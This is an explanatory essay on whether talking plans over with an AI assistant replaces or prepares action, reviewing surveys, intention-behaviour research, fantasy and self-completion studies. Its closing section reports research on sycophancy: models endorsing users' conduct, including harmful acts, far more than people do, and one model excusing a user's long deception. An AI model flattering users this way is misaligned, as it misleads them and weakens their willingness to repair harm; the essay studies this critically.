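# When rehearsing with an AI assistant replaces action instead of preparing for it

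## What it means for rehearsal to replace action

People often talk things over before acting, whether they are applying for a job, moving to another city or dealing with a family quarrel. They have long done this with friends, with therapists or in diaries, and many now turn to an AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that replies in ordinary language at any hour. Rehearsal means imagining, talking through or practising an action before taking it. Follow-through means carrying out the intended step outside the conversation.

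Rehearsal can help people follow through, as when a nervous speaker practises a talk and then gives it. It can also replace the action: the person closes the app feeling that something has happened, but never takes the step they rehearsed. The two can look identical within the conversation, so telling them apart requires comparing what the person did with what they would have done without rehearsing.

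### What people do with an assistant beforehand

In an invented case, Ruth said something cruel to her brother at a family dinner, has not spoken to him since, and means to apologise. She could use an AI assistant in three ways, and could easily do all three in one evening. She may imagine an outcome, such as the two of them laughing about it by summer. Psychologists call such a picture a positive fantasy when it is pleasant, idealised and free of effort. She may reflect on the problem, asking why she said it, whether he would want to hear from her, and whether to write or ring. Or she may practise the exchange, with the assistant playing her brother while she tries out opening sentences.

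In an interview for *Stop Letting AI Run Your Social Life* (Haupt, 2026), Stanford psychiatrist Nina Vasan described patients and users who rehearse hard conversations with a chatbot before having them. Some people with social anxiety finally asked someone on a date because an assistant had helped with the message. Others relied so heavily on generated replies that they felt like strangers in their own relationships. These are one clinician's observations and don't show how often either outcome occurs.

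About half of US adults use chatbots and roughly one in four do so daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Fewer use them for emotional support or advice, and the share who ever do falls steeply with age, from 20% of adults under 30 to 13% at ages 30 to 49, 4% at 50 to 64 and 2% from 65 up, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

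The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey run by Elon University in May 2026, is the closest thing to a count of rehearsal. It found that 27% of US adults who use the internet had used a chatbot for at least one social or personal purpose in the past six months. That figure is broad because it includes people who used a chatbot to amuse themselves, which was the most common purpose, at 66% of the group. In the detailed tables from Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the survey, 38% of the group had asked for advice on personal matters, 32% had discussed their feelings, and 17% had role-played scenarios they might face. So about one in ten internet-using adults had sought personal advice from a chatbot, and about one in twenty had practised a situation in advance. The questionnaire had no item for picturing a hoped-for future.

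The numbers from message logs are much smaller. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) classified about 639,000 conversations and found that in roughly 6% of them, the person asked what they should do in their own life. Of that 6%, 26% concerned work and 12% relationships. OpenAI reported in 2025 that 49% of ChatGPT messages were questions or requests for advice, 40% were requests for a piece of work, and 11% were personal expression, exploration or play. In the United Nations University summary of the same study, relationships and personal reflection account for 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play for 0.4%.

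The surveys and the logs are consistent because the surveys count people and the logs count traffic. Someone who asks for twenty recipes and one opinion on a draft apology would answer "yes" in a survey, but only one of their twenty-one requests in a log would be rehearsal. The logs' role-play category is also a poor guide because it includes games, and Ruth's practice apology may well be classified under relationships instead. Rehearsal seems to be a small part of what assistants do, though it is fairly common for users to have tried it.

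### Substitution and preparation

Whether any of this replaces action depends on two probabilities. Let *p*₁ be the chance that Ruth apologises by a set date if she has the conversation, and *p*₀ the chance that she does so by the same date if she does not have it. The effect of the conversation on her follow-through is the difference:

effect = *p*₁ − *p*₀

Substitution means that the conversation makes a wanted action less likely than it would have been otherwise. Preparation means that the conversation makes the action more likely, or makes it go better without changing its likelihood, for example because Ruth no longer opens with an excuse.

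In a hypothetical example, 100 people intend to apologise to a sibling, and all of them still want to after two weeks. Without a conversation with the assistant, 40 apologise in that time. After one kind of conversation, 30 do, and after another kind, 50 do. The first kind is substitution because it lowers the rate by ten percentage points, and the second is preparation because it raises the rate by ten. The 30 people who apologised after the harmful kind could each sincerely report that the assistant had helped, and 50 people did not apologise even after the helpful kind.

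Nobody can observe both probabilities for Ruth, because she either has the conversation or does not. Researchers can only estimate the difference across groups, ideally by randomly assigning who gets which conversation. Opposite effects also cancel out in a group figure. A fall from 40 to 30 could mean that the conversation stopped ten people from acting and prompted nobody to act, or that it stopped twenty and prompted ten others.

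The comparison needs a fixed date and a specific account of what Ruth would have done without the conversation. The date matters because a conversation that leads her to wait for a calmer moment may lower the count at two weeks and raise it at three months. If she would otherwise have called a friend who told her to get on with it, *p*₀ is probably higher than if she would have watched television, and the same conversation looks worse. Anthropic found that 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned other sources of support, including family, friends and professionals, but its researchers acknowledge that transcripts cannot show whom people would have asked instead or how they acted afterwards.

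Surveys of users have the same problem. Kim (2026), in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아* ("I like you better than people"), reported on a poll of 1,110 young Korean job-seekers in which 70% had confided in an AI, and 76% of those had at some point acted on its advice. The poll had no comparison group, so it can't show whether confiding in an AI prepared them to act. Some of them would have acted anyway, and some of the advice may have been to leave things alone.

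A figure that seems to support the opposite conclusion has the same flaw. *AI writing use linked to weaker live chat confidence* (Laguilles, 2026) described a survey of 1,002 US workers in which 63% said they used AI to avoid difficult conversations at work. Preply, which ran the survey, sells language lessons and has an interest in the answer. Even if the figure is accurate, a worker who sends a well-drafted message instead of having a tense meeting may have settled the matter, and one who would otherwise have said nothing has done more than before.

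### When nothing follows and nothing is wrong

The definition applies only to an action the person *wanted* to take. Ruth may talk for an hour, never apologise, and lose nothing if she did not want to apologise.

She may decide against the step. While going over the dinner, she may remember that her brother asked her not to contact him until after his exams, or conclude that the cruel remark was his. Reflection is partly meant to help people decide, and thinking clearly sometimes leads them to drop a plan. She may also give up the larger goal. If she has spent ten years trying to win her brother over, stopping may free her to spend time with people who want her company.

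Ruth may instead only want to be heard. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) classifies a message as "expressing" when the user voices views or feelings and seeks neither information nor action. If Ruth hasn't yet thought of ringing anyone and only tells the assistant that she feels awful, an assistant that urges her to ring someone has misread her.

Some cases fall between substitution and a decision not to act. A soothing conversation might weaken Ruth's wish to apologise without giving her any reason against it, and she might then call the result a decision. Asking her about it two weeks later helps, though not completely. If she says she still means to apologise but hasn't, this may be substitution. If she says she no longer wants to, it matters whether she can name something she learned about the situation or can say only that the urge passed. Some cases will stay unclear, and it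 would be equally wrong to count all lapsed plans as failures or none of them.

### The gap between intending and doing

Most of the people in the invented example fail to apologise even when no assistant is involved. Such failures are common, and psychologists call the difference between what people intend to do and what they do the intention–behaviour gap. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) defines an intention as an instruction people give themselves, either to reach an outcome ("I intend to make peace with my brother") or to do a particular thing ("I intend to ring him on Sunday").

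One measure of the gap is the share of people who intended to act but did not. *Beyond the cross-section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 46% for physical activity. In Ruth's group the gap would be 60% with no conversation, 70% after the harmful one and 50% after the helpful one. Sheeran and Webb call people who mean to act but do not "inclined abstainers". Inclined abstainers account for most of the mismatch between intention and behaviour, and little of it comes from people who act without having intended to.

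Strengthening a person's intention to act may only partly solve the problem, because behaviour tends to change less than intention does. The meta-analysis *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled the results of 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment or control group, and in which the treatment clearly strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by *d* = 0.66 and behaviour changed by *d* = 0.36.

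The letter *d* stands for a standardised effect size, a way to compare results from studies that used different scales. Researchers take the difference between the averages of two groups and divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their average:

*d* = (average of treated group − average of control group) / standard deviation

By convention, a *d* of about 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Many papers instead report *g*, which is *d* corrected slightly downward because *d* tends to overestimate effects in small samples. With twenty people in each group the correction is about 2%, so a reader can treat the two alike. Groups overlap heavily at these sizes. If scores follow a bell curve and *d* is 0.36, a randomly chosen treated person outscores a randomly chosen untreated one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there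 were no effect.

For a yes-or-no outcome such as an apology, statisticians can convert percentages to the same scale. The invented fall from 40 to 30 apologies corresponds to a *d* of about −0.24, and the rise from 40 to 50 to about 0.22. Webb and Sheeran's effect of 0.36 is larger than either, equivalent to a rise from 40 to roughly 56 apologies. Strengthening an intention does tend to change behaviour, but behaviour changes only a little more than half as much as intention does.

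Observational studies suggest a closer link between intention and behaviour than experiments do. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) compares reviews of both kinds of study using correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlations are 0.40 to 0.48 in the observational studies and 0.08 to 0.18 in the experiments. The experiments are the better guide here, because people who already intend to do something often also have the habit and the opportunity, which a pep talk doesn't supply.

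In the Elon survey, 75% of the personal users said they often or sometimes feel "motivated" after interacting with AI. Feeling motivated is closer to intending to act than to acting, and the experiments suggest that only some of that motivation leads to action. The survey did not cover what users did afterwards.

The rest is lost for ordinary reasons. People forget. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of healthy young participants failed to carry out an intended act after a five-second delay, and 24% failed when their attention was divided. People also miss a good moment because it is short or because they have not decided how to act. They skip a necessary first step, such as finding out the brother's new number. Or they pick up the phone and have second thoughts because they feel a fear they had not felt the evening before. If-then plans, which tie an act to a particular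 situation, are meant to prevent several of these failures.

Intentions also shift on their own. Jekauc and colleagues point to a study of daily exercise in which 71% of the variation in intentions came from changes within the same person from day to day, rather than from differences between people. Across seven studies of physical activity that Conner and Norman cite, intention and behaviour correlated at 0.60 when the intention held steady and at 0.27 when it did not. Ruth may close the assistant at eleven at night fully resolved to ring her brother on Sunday, but her resolve at that moment is weaker evidence that she will call than it feels. If the assistant asks how determined she is only then, her answer may no longer hold by morning.

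## How imagining success can lower effort

Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to describe next summer with her brother, and it writes a page in which they cook together, tease each other and never mention the dinner. She enjoys reading it. The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen and her colleagues have argued since the early 1990s that enjoying an imagined success like this can reduce the effort people put into achieving it.

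In *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, Kappes and Oettingen (2011) argue that a positive fantasy lets a person enjoy the wished-for outcome in advance. Because the outcome already feels present and the fantasy leaves out the hard parts, effort seems unnecessary. Energization, the readiness to exert effort, then falls, and the person does less. Kappes and Oettingen compare this state to the relaxation that follows a real success. The fantasy may also hide obstacles, so the person never plans for them.

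A fantasy can be idealised without being unrealistic. Ruth's summer could happen more or less as described, but the page leaves out the phone call that would have to come first. Oettingen and Reininger (2016) limit the expected harm to wishes that are challenging to fulfil. For easy acts, a pleasant fantasy may be enough to prompt action. Kappes and Oettingen cite experiments from 1982 in which imagining the act made people more likely to return a prepaid postcard or accept a free trial of cable television.

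### Fantasies and expectations

An expectation of success is a judgement of how likely an outcome is, while a fantasy is an image of it. Ruth can put her chance of being forgiven at 30% and still daydream about the summer, or think forgiveness nearly certain and never picture it. *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future* (Oettingen and Mayer, 2002) traces the distinction to the philosopher William James, who separated believing in a thing from imagining it. Expectations draw on experience, so someone who has mended quarrels before has reason to think another attempt will work. People can fantasise about success without any such experience.

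The distinction between expectations and fantasies matters because much of the evidence for positive thinking concerns expectations. People with higher expectations also tend to have more positive fantasies, and the correlation between the two ranged from 0.21 to 0.37 in Oettingen and Mayer's four studies. To separate them, Oettingen and Mayer used partial correlations, which measure how fantasies relate to an outcome among people with similar expectations, and how expectations relate to it among people with similar fantasies.

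*Expectation, Fantasy, and Weight Loss* (Oettingen and Wadden, 1991) reported the first test, which followed 25 women with obesity through a year-long weight-loss programme. Before the programme began, each woman rated how likely she was to reach her goal weight. She also finished four short stories in writing, including one in which she has completed the programme and is waiting for a friend she has not seen for a year, and then rated how positive and how negative her images were. A year later, women with higher expectations had lost more weight, and women with more positive fantasies had lost less.

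The harm appeared only among women with low expectations, and fantasies made no difference for women with high expectations. Women with higher expectations attended more of the weekly sessions, but attendance was unrelated to fantasies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fantasies lower effort. Oettingen and Wadden suggested that fantasies might affect impulsive eating more than deliberate choices such as attendance. They called the study a pilot, and only 20 women remained to be weighed at the end of the year.

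Oettingen and Mayer then studied German students looking for a first job, American students with a crush, students facing an exam, and patients about to have a hip replaced. The table gives partial correlations between positive fantasies and later success. A negative figure means people with more positive fantasies tended to do worse.

| Outcome | People | Expectation | Fantasy | Fantasy, without adjusting for expectation |
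|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job offers over two years | 40 | 0.41 | −0.39 | −0.26 |
| Relationship with the crush after about five months | 77 | 0.55 | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| Improvement in course grade over six weeks | 117 | 0.21 | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Movement of the hip joint two weeks after surgery | 51 | 0.27 | −0.43 | −0.37 |

Students with more positive fantasies also made less effort. They sent out fewer job applications (−0.40), studied less (−0.25) and were less likely to tell their crush how they felt (−0.21). Students with higher expectations studied more but did not send out more job applications.

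The hip study is the most persuasive of the four. Physical therapists, not patients, judged the recovery, and the result held after the researchers adjusted for gender, weight and the condition of the hip before surgery. The job study lost more than half of its 83 original participants. Its salary result and the exam study's course-grade result are statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. None of the four studies can show that fantasies caused the poorer results. Conscientious people may both picture what could go wrong and work harder, and if so, changing their fantasies would not change their results.

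### Four experiments on energy

To test for a causal effect, Kappes and Oettingen randomly assigned students to different kinds of fantasy. In two of their four experiments, they used systolic blood pressure to measure how energized the students were. Systolic pressure is the peak pressure at each heartbeat, and it rises when the heart contracts harder in preparation for effort.

In the first experiment, 164 female students spent three minutes imagining themselves in beautiful high-heeled shoes. For three more minutes, one group kept imagining how good they looked and how much everyone admired them. The other group questioned whether the shoes were so wonderful, and one woman wrote about a blister. Blood pressure fell by 1.73 mmHg in the fantasy group and rose by 0.23 mmHg in the questioning group. This difference is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.3, with a *p*-value just under .05, the conventional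 threshold for significance. A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two treatments had the same effect.

The students did not have to buy any shoes, so relaxing was a reasonable response. The next experiment therefore gave 50 students a task to prepare for, an essay contest with a $200 prize. Half imagined winning, and half imagined that they might not win and that things would go badly. They then rated how excited, enthusiastic and active they felt from 1 to 5. The average was 2.18 after the positive fantasy and 2.75 after the negative one (*p* = .04). Kappes and Oettingen report no measure of the essays. They also acknowledge that the negative thoughts may have raised energy, rather than the positive ones lowering it.

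To deal with that, they asked students in the third experiment to write about the coming week. One group imagined that everything would go really well, and the other wrote down its thoughts and daydreams. The fantasy group felt less energised straight afterwards (2.27 against 3.00, *p* = .01). A week later, its members also reported accomplishing less (an average of 5.74 against 6.57 on a seven-point scale, *p* = .05). Statistically, the difference in initial energy accounted for the difference in accomplishment.

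This is the only one of the four experiments that followed people into their lives, and it is weaker than it looks:

- Of the 49 students who started, 40 came back. The fantasy group lost 6 of 23 and the comparison group 3 of 26.
- One of the seven questions about accomplishment asked how the week compared with the way the student had imagined it. A student who has just imagined a perfect week will tend to score lower on that question even if the week was the same.
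- The comparison group was not neutral. When an assistant coded the texts, 95% of that group had mentioned a problem or doubted that the week would be wonderful, against 44% of the fantasy group. The experiment may show a benefit of thinking about problems.
- The comparison group's average of 6.57 came with a standard deviation of 1.26. On a scale that stops at 7, this requires nearly everyone to score close to the maximum and a few people to score very low, so the published figures may contain an error.

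The last experiment tested whether a fantasy lowers energy more when it is about meeting a pressing need. Eighty students who had gone at least four hours without food or drink ate dry, salty crackers. Half could then drink as much water as they liked. Everyone read a short scene about either getting an A on an exam or drinking a glass of iced water. Among students who had drunk, blood pressure fell by 7.11 mmHg after the exam scene and by 1.62 mmHg after the water scene. Among those still thirsty, it fell by 4.50 mmHg after the water scene and did not change after the exam scene.

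This reversal is the best evidence in the paper, because sitting still would have lowered blood pressure equally in all four groups. It suggests that imagining something pleasant relaxes people most when they badly want it, but it does not show that they then do less to get it.

The four experiments measured blood pressure, feelings and students' accounts of their own week, but none directly observed what participants did. The samples were also small for the effects reported. If the true effect on accomplishment were the size found in the week experiment (*d* of about 0.64), another study with the same number of students would fail to detect it about half the time. Several key results were close to the .05 significance threshold, and such results are less likely to replicate than results with much lower p-values.

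### Results from other researchers

The broadest independent evidence, however, suggests that imagining success improves later behaviour. *Synthesizing the effects of mental simulation on behavior change* (Cole, Smith and colleagues, 2021) pooled 123 comparisons from 94 studies that randomly assigned people either to imagine something or to a control group. Across 15 studies, imagining a desired outcome improved later behaviour by an average of *g* = 0.23, about the size of the rise from 40 to 50 apologies in the invented example. If fantasies of success generally reduced effort, the average should have been negative.

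The effect was larger, at 0.61 across eight studies, when people imagined both the outcome and a barrier to it, as in a technique called mental contrasting. Imagining a bad outcome or a poor performance had no reliable effect, though only a handful of studies tested either. The differences between types of imagery were not statistically significant overall, so this ranking is provisional.

Differences in method partly reconcile the two bodies of work. Cole and colleagues compared imagery with no imagery, while Kappes and Oettingen mostly compared pleasant images with doubtful or unpleasant ones. Imagining success could be better than imagining nothing and still be worse than thinking about what might go wrong. People told to imagine a good result also don't necessarily form an effortless, idealised picture. Of the pooled comparisons with reported timing, 59% measured behaviour on the day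 of the exercise, which may favour tasks that are easier to start than a difficult phone call.

These explanations are plausible, but they narrow the original claim considerably. Imagining success may lower effort when the picture is idealised, the goal is hard and the person has time to neglect it, but it does not do so as a general rule.

A small study of real exams offers little support even for that. Clayton McClure, Cole and Barzykowski (2025), in *On the Dangers of Overthinking*, asked psychology students at a Polish university to write about doing well in an exam about three weeks away. Twenty-nine described only success, and 32 described success and then obstacles. The two groups' grades did not differ reliably. Among the students who named obstacles, those whose minds wandered to the exam more often tended to get lower grades. The students chose what to write, and the groups were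 too small to rule out a modest difference, so the result does not refute the theory. It does suggest that thinking about obstacles can turn into worry.

### Imagining the work

People can also imagine how they will reach a goal. In *From Thought to Action*, Pham and Taylor (1999) asked first-year college students to do a mental exercise for five to seven days before a midterm. Some imagined getting a good grade, some imagined the study habits that would lead to one, and some imagined both. A control group monitored its studying. Imagining the study habits led students to study more and improved their grades, and the researchers traced the better grades to more planning and less anxiety.

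For Ruth, the equivalent would be to imagine finding her brother's new number, sitting down after work on Sunday, hearing him answer coldly and saying her first sentence anyway. Shifting attention from the outcome to the process may not be enough, because people can idealise the process too. One of Oettingen and Mayer's hip patients pictured walking quickly and easily down the stairs, without help, to buy a newspaper. Pham and Taylor's students, by contrast, imagined the effort of studying.

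Later results are mixed. In *Changing eating behaviour vs. losing weight* (2012), which followed 126 overweight women for six weeks, those who focused on what they ate lost more weight, and those who focused on the weight itself dieted less successfully. The women were not assigned a focus, so other differences between them may explain the result. *Is Failing to Plan Always Planning to Fail?* reports, by contrast, that people disengaged from a goal after imagining the process but not after imagining the outcome. One possible reason is that imagining the work in detail makes the goal seem less worthwhile. Across the five studies of process imagery that Cole and colleagues pooled, the average benefit was 0.17, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. There is good evidence that imagining the work helps with exams, but it may not help with other goals.

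### Feeling better now and worse later

Oettingen, Mayer and Portnow (2016) reported in *Pleasure Now, Pain Later* that the pleasure of a positive fantasy, which might be worth having even if it does nothing for the goal, may not last. In four studies, people with more positive fantasies had fewer symptoms of depression at the start, but their symptoms rose more, or fell less, over the following months. In the last study, worse course grades accounted for part of this link.

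In three of the four studies, people with more positive fantasies still had slightly fewer symptoms at the end than others, although the title suggests they ended up more depressed. The difference was in how symptoms changed from the starting point, and this may simply reflect regression to the mean. People who score unusually high on a questionnaire tend to score closer to the average the next time, because a passing bad spell often contributed to the first score. People with gloomier fantasies started with more symptoms, so this effect could have lowered their scores more.

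The table shows the correlation between positive fantasies and symptoms. The last column, a rough calculation from the published figures, shows the correlation expected between fantasies and change in symptoms if fantasies were linked to later symptoms only through their link to starting symptoms.

| Group and interval | Symptoms at start | Symptoms at end | Change in symptoms | Change from regression to the mean alone |
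|---|---|---|---|---|
| College students, 1 month | −0.29 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Schoolchildren, 7 months | −0.29 | −0.09 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Students who rated their thoughts through the day, 6 months | −0.43 | −0.28 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| College students, 2 months | −0.33 | −0.15 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Regression to the mean could explain nearly all of the result in one study and much of it in two others. Only the one-month study's result is clearly larger than regression to the mean would produce, and about a quarter of its participants, who had more symptoms than the rest, did not return. Oettingen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out regression to the mean or show that fantasies cause depression. They have better evidence that pleasant fantasies and good mood go together in the moment. Ruth's lighter mood after reading about the summer is therefore weak evidence of whether she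 will ring.

### When an assistant writes the scene

An assistant can, on request, write a scene in which the user succeeds, or play the user's future self and look back on how well things went. None of the experiments above used an AI, so applying their findings to such conversations is an inference.

The thirst experiment gives the inference some support. Its participants read a few sentences that the researchers had written instead of inventing their own fantasies, and the exam scene produced the largest fall in blood pressure in the paper. An assistant can write a much longer scene, with the brother's name and the right kitchen in it, and revise it until every detail seems right. If fantasies relax people most when they depict something badly wanted, a personal scene should relax them more than a generic one.

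But a conversation, unlike a fixed script, can change direction. Even when Kappes and Oettingen told students to imagine a perfect week, 44% brought up a problem or a doubt. Ruth may well do the same by asking what happens if he hangs up, and the assistant can then help her think about it. Cole and colleagues also found a positive average, which is another reason not to assume that a success scene does harm.

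A harmful scene would also be hard to spot from its wording. In the hip study, patients' own ratings of how positive their images felt predicted how well they recovered, but two readers' scores of how far each patient's text idealised the recovery did not. A developer who searched transcripts for rosy language might therefore flag many harmless conversations and miss some harmful ones.

A simulated future self makes fantasy harder to distinguish from expectation because it describes the wished-for outcome as if it had already happened. This might raise Ruth's expectation of success, and in Oettingen and Mayer's studies, people with higher expectations tended to get better results. But those people presumably based their expectations on what they knew about themselves and their circumstances. The assistant has no information about her brother beyond what Ruth has told it, so its confident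 account of next summer gives her no new reason to think he will forgive her.

Whether the assistant plays a future self probably matters less than what that future self describes. It could tell Ruth only that she and her brother laugh about the dinner now, or it could recall that she rang twice before he picked up, that the first minute was awful, and that she had written her opening sentence on an envelope. Research on imagery modestly supports the second version, because it includes the difficulty and the work.

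Free fantasies can still be useful. Oettingen and Mayer think they can help people explore what they might want before settling on a goal. Kappes and Oettingen add that when a need cannot be met yet, fantasies may calm the person enough to get on with other things. If Ruth's brother has asked her not to contact him until his exams are over, she has no phone call to make this week, so spending an evening imagining the summer need not delay one.

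## How being heard, comforted or agreed with can replace acting

Besides giving Ruth a pleasant fantasy, the assistant can acknowledge her plans, take her side and comfort her, much as a friend might. Suppose she types that she is going to ring her brother on Sunday. The assistant replies that this takes courage, that most people would have snapped after a dinner like that, and that she should go easy on herself tonight.

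Being heard, comforted or agreed with could give her the nerve to ring her brother, but it could also weaken her reasons for ringing. She wants to apologise partly because she wants to be a good sister, but also because she thinks she was in the wrong and feels terrible. A conversation that makes her feel like a good sister, persuades her she was right or lifts her mood may remove those reasons before she has apologised.

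### Being heard

Some goals are about becoming a certain kind of person, such as a lawyer, a scientist or a good parent. The psychologists Robert Wicklund and Peter Gollwitzer, who set out self-completion theory in 1982, called these identity goals. No single act completes such a goal, so people judge their progress by symbols, such as giving a lecture, owning the right equipment or describing themselves as skilled. Someone who lacks one symbol feels incomplete and looks for another. A symbol makes someone feel more complete when other people notice it.

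Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues (2009), in *When Intentions Go Public*, argued that a stated intention can serve as a symbol of the identity a person wants. A student who tells someone that she will read law journals regularly may already feel more like a lawyer, and so feel less need to read them. The idea drew on German experiments from the 1920s and 1930s, in which a substitute task could satisfy people's original intention if someone saw them do it.

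Gollwitzer and colleagues tested the idea on students at German universities. In one experiment, 49 psychology students wrote down their two most important study intentions for the coming week. The experimenter either read the intentions, supposedly to check that the student had understood the instructions, or said the page was there by mistake and she would throw it away. A week later, the students reported which days they had acted on each intention.

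Two other experiments timed how long students spent acting on an intention. Law students rated how firmly they intended to make the best use of educational opportunities in law, and the experimenter either checked the answer with them or had them drop the anonymous form into a box. She then gave them 45 minutes to work on criminal cases, with extra time to finish the last one. Psychology students rated their intention to watch recordings of therapy sessions, and later could watch one for up to 40 minutes, stopping whenever they liked.

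| Students | Measure | Experimenter noticed the intention | Experimenter did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 psychology students | Days on which they acted | 1.92 | 2.70 |
| 30 law students | Minutes on law cases | 41.5 | 45.7 |
| 29 aspiring clinical psychologists | Minutes watching therapy | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| The 13 of them with strong commitment | Minutes watching therapy | 28.0 | 39.2 |
| The 16 of them with weak commitment | Minutes watching therapy | 30.7 | 30.9 |

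The last two rows matter most to the theory, because it predicts that a symbol will satisfy only people who care about the identity it stands for. Gollwitzer and colleagues judged commitment by asking whether a student would change universities for better training. The experimenter's attention also made no difference to students who planned to enter other branches of psychology.

In a fourth experiment, 24 law students either told the experimenter and two supposed classmates what they intended to do for their careers, or rated pictures of landscapes. They then showed how much they felt like a jurist by marking a line below pictures of a judge in increasing sizes. The students who had shared their intentions averaged 4.19, compared with 3.10 for the others.

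These results are suggestive, but the four experiments included only 168 students in total. The eleven-minute difference comes from 13 people, with a *d* of 2.96. If the effect were that large, there would be about a 98% chance that a student whose intention went unnoticed would watch for longer than one whose intention the experimenter had noticed. A glance at a questionnaire is unlikely to have so large an effect, and very small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. The week-long experiment relied on the students' own reports, and its data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to a difference of about a day and a half. For the aspiring clinical psychologists as a whole, the difference is significant only on a one-sided test.

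The explanation is less certain than the results. None of the experiments measured both how complete students felt and how much they then did. In the fourth, one group had been talking about law careers and the other looking at landscapes, so having an audience was not the only difference between them.

In *Does disclosing intention make it less likely that we act on it?*, Glessmer looked for later research and found no clear answer. One study she describes found that people who saw themselves as environmentally minded generally had stronger intentions to act that way. The link disappeared among those who had already done a lot for the environment and whose values had majority support. This fits self-completion theory, but it concerns past behaviour rather than a newly announced plan.

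Research on public commitment mostly points the other way. People who announce a plan may want to stay consistent with what they said, or may expect to be held accountable for it. *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb, Chang and colleagues, 2016) pooled 138 experiments (19,951 participants) that encouraged people to monitor their progress. The average benefit was *d* = 0.40, equivalent to a rise from 40 to about 58 apologies in the invented example, and it was larger when people reported their results or made them public. Another meta-analysis, *Unique Effects of Goal Setting on Behavior Change*, concluded that goals work best when people set them publicly and face to face. Both conclusions about publicity rest on comparisons between studies, which may have differed in other ways.

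The two lines of research are compatible. An audience can give aspiring lawyers part of what they want, which is to be seen as lawyers, but it can't supply the weight loss that people usually want when they announce a plan to lose weight. What the audience hears also matters. Harkin and colleagues found larger benefits when people reported results, whereas the German experimenters only noticed what students intended to do. Gollwitzer and colleagues suggested that a more specific intention might help committed people, because an audience can more easily check whether they have carried it out.

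No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling an AI about an identity-related intention makes people feel more complete or do less. There is better evidence that an AI can make people feel accountable. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set goals with an AI career coach, after a written questionnaire on similar topics, or with no support. Immediately afterwards, participants rated how accountable they felt to the goal-setting system for reaching their goals. The coach's users felt more accountable than those who filled in the questionnaire (*d* = 0.43) or had no support (*d* = 0.68). But the coach users' average rating was only about the midpoint of the seven-point scale, by a rough calculation from the published figures.

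Two weeks later, the AI group reported more progress than the group with no support (*d* = 0.33), but not reliably more than the questionnaire group (*d* = 0.08). Feeling more accountable was weakly correlated with reporting more progress (0.19), but the researchers did not randomly assign feelings of accountability, so conscientious people may have scored higher on both. The analysis included 323 of the 517 participants. Many of the others had abandoned the questionnaire, which took at least 20 minutes. If the less diligent people gave up, the comparison with the questionnaire group may understate the AI coach's advantage.

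The trial does show that some people feel accountable to a chatbot, at least one that has a name, asks questions and invites them to check in later. If telling an AI about a plan can make people feel accountable, it may also make the plan feel partly accomplished. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the assistant does with the plan.

Self-completion theory applies to Ruth only if she cares about being a good sister, not just about ending the quarrel. If she does, she should be wary of feeling like a better sister on Saturday night because she has typed her plan. If being heard has helped, she will feel less alone with the task but still know that she has to make the call, and she may expect someone to ask on Monday how it went. An experimenter could test the difference by having an assistant praise some people's plans, ask other people to report back, and only save the plans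 of the rest, then counting how many in each group acted.

### Being agreed with

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts support. In personal matters it often means endorsing what the user did. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, measured how often 11 models did this, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama:

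- On 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more than people did. The human rate was 39%.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models endorsed the action in 51% of cases. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong.
- On 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, including deception and law-breaking, they endorsed the act 47% of the time.

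The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans", appears to be the average of these three numbers. If so, the gap is 49 percentage points, which doesn't mean the models agreed about one and a half times as often as people. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, and their rates may differ.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 US participants. In two, people imagined being in a dilemma taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or a critical model over eight turns. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, take the initiative to improve things or change their own behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower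 the ratings were after endorsement than after criticism.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dilemma, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

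Neither the tone of a reply nor its label as AI or human made a reliable difference to these judgements. People trusted replies labelled as AI less, but were influenced by them just as much. Endorsement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. This is a concern with chatbots because, according to Stanford's (2026) account of the research, the models rarely told users outright that they were right, so their endorsement can seem objective. When one user described pretending to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, a model replied that the behaviour seemed "to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

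The ratings measure willingness, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised. The closest measure of behaviour was a letter that participants wrote to the other person during the study, though writing a letter for an experimenter is much easier than sending one. In the letter, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

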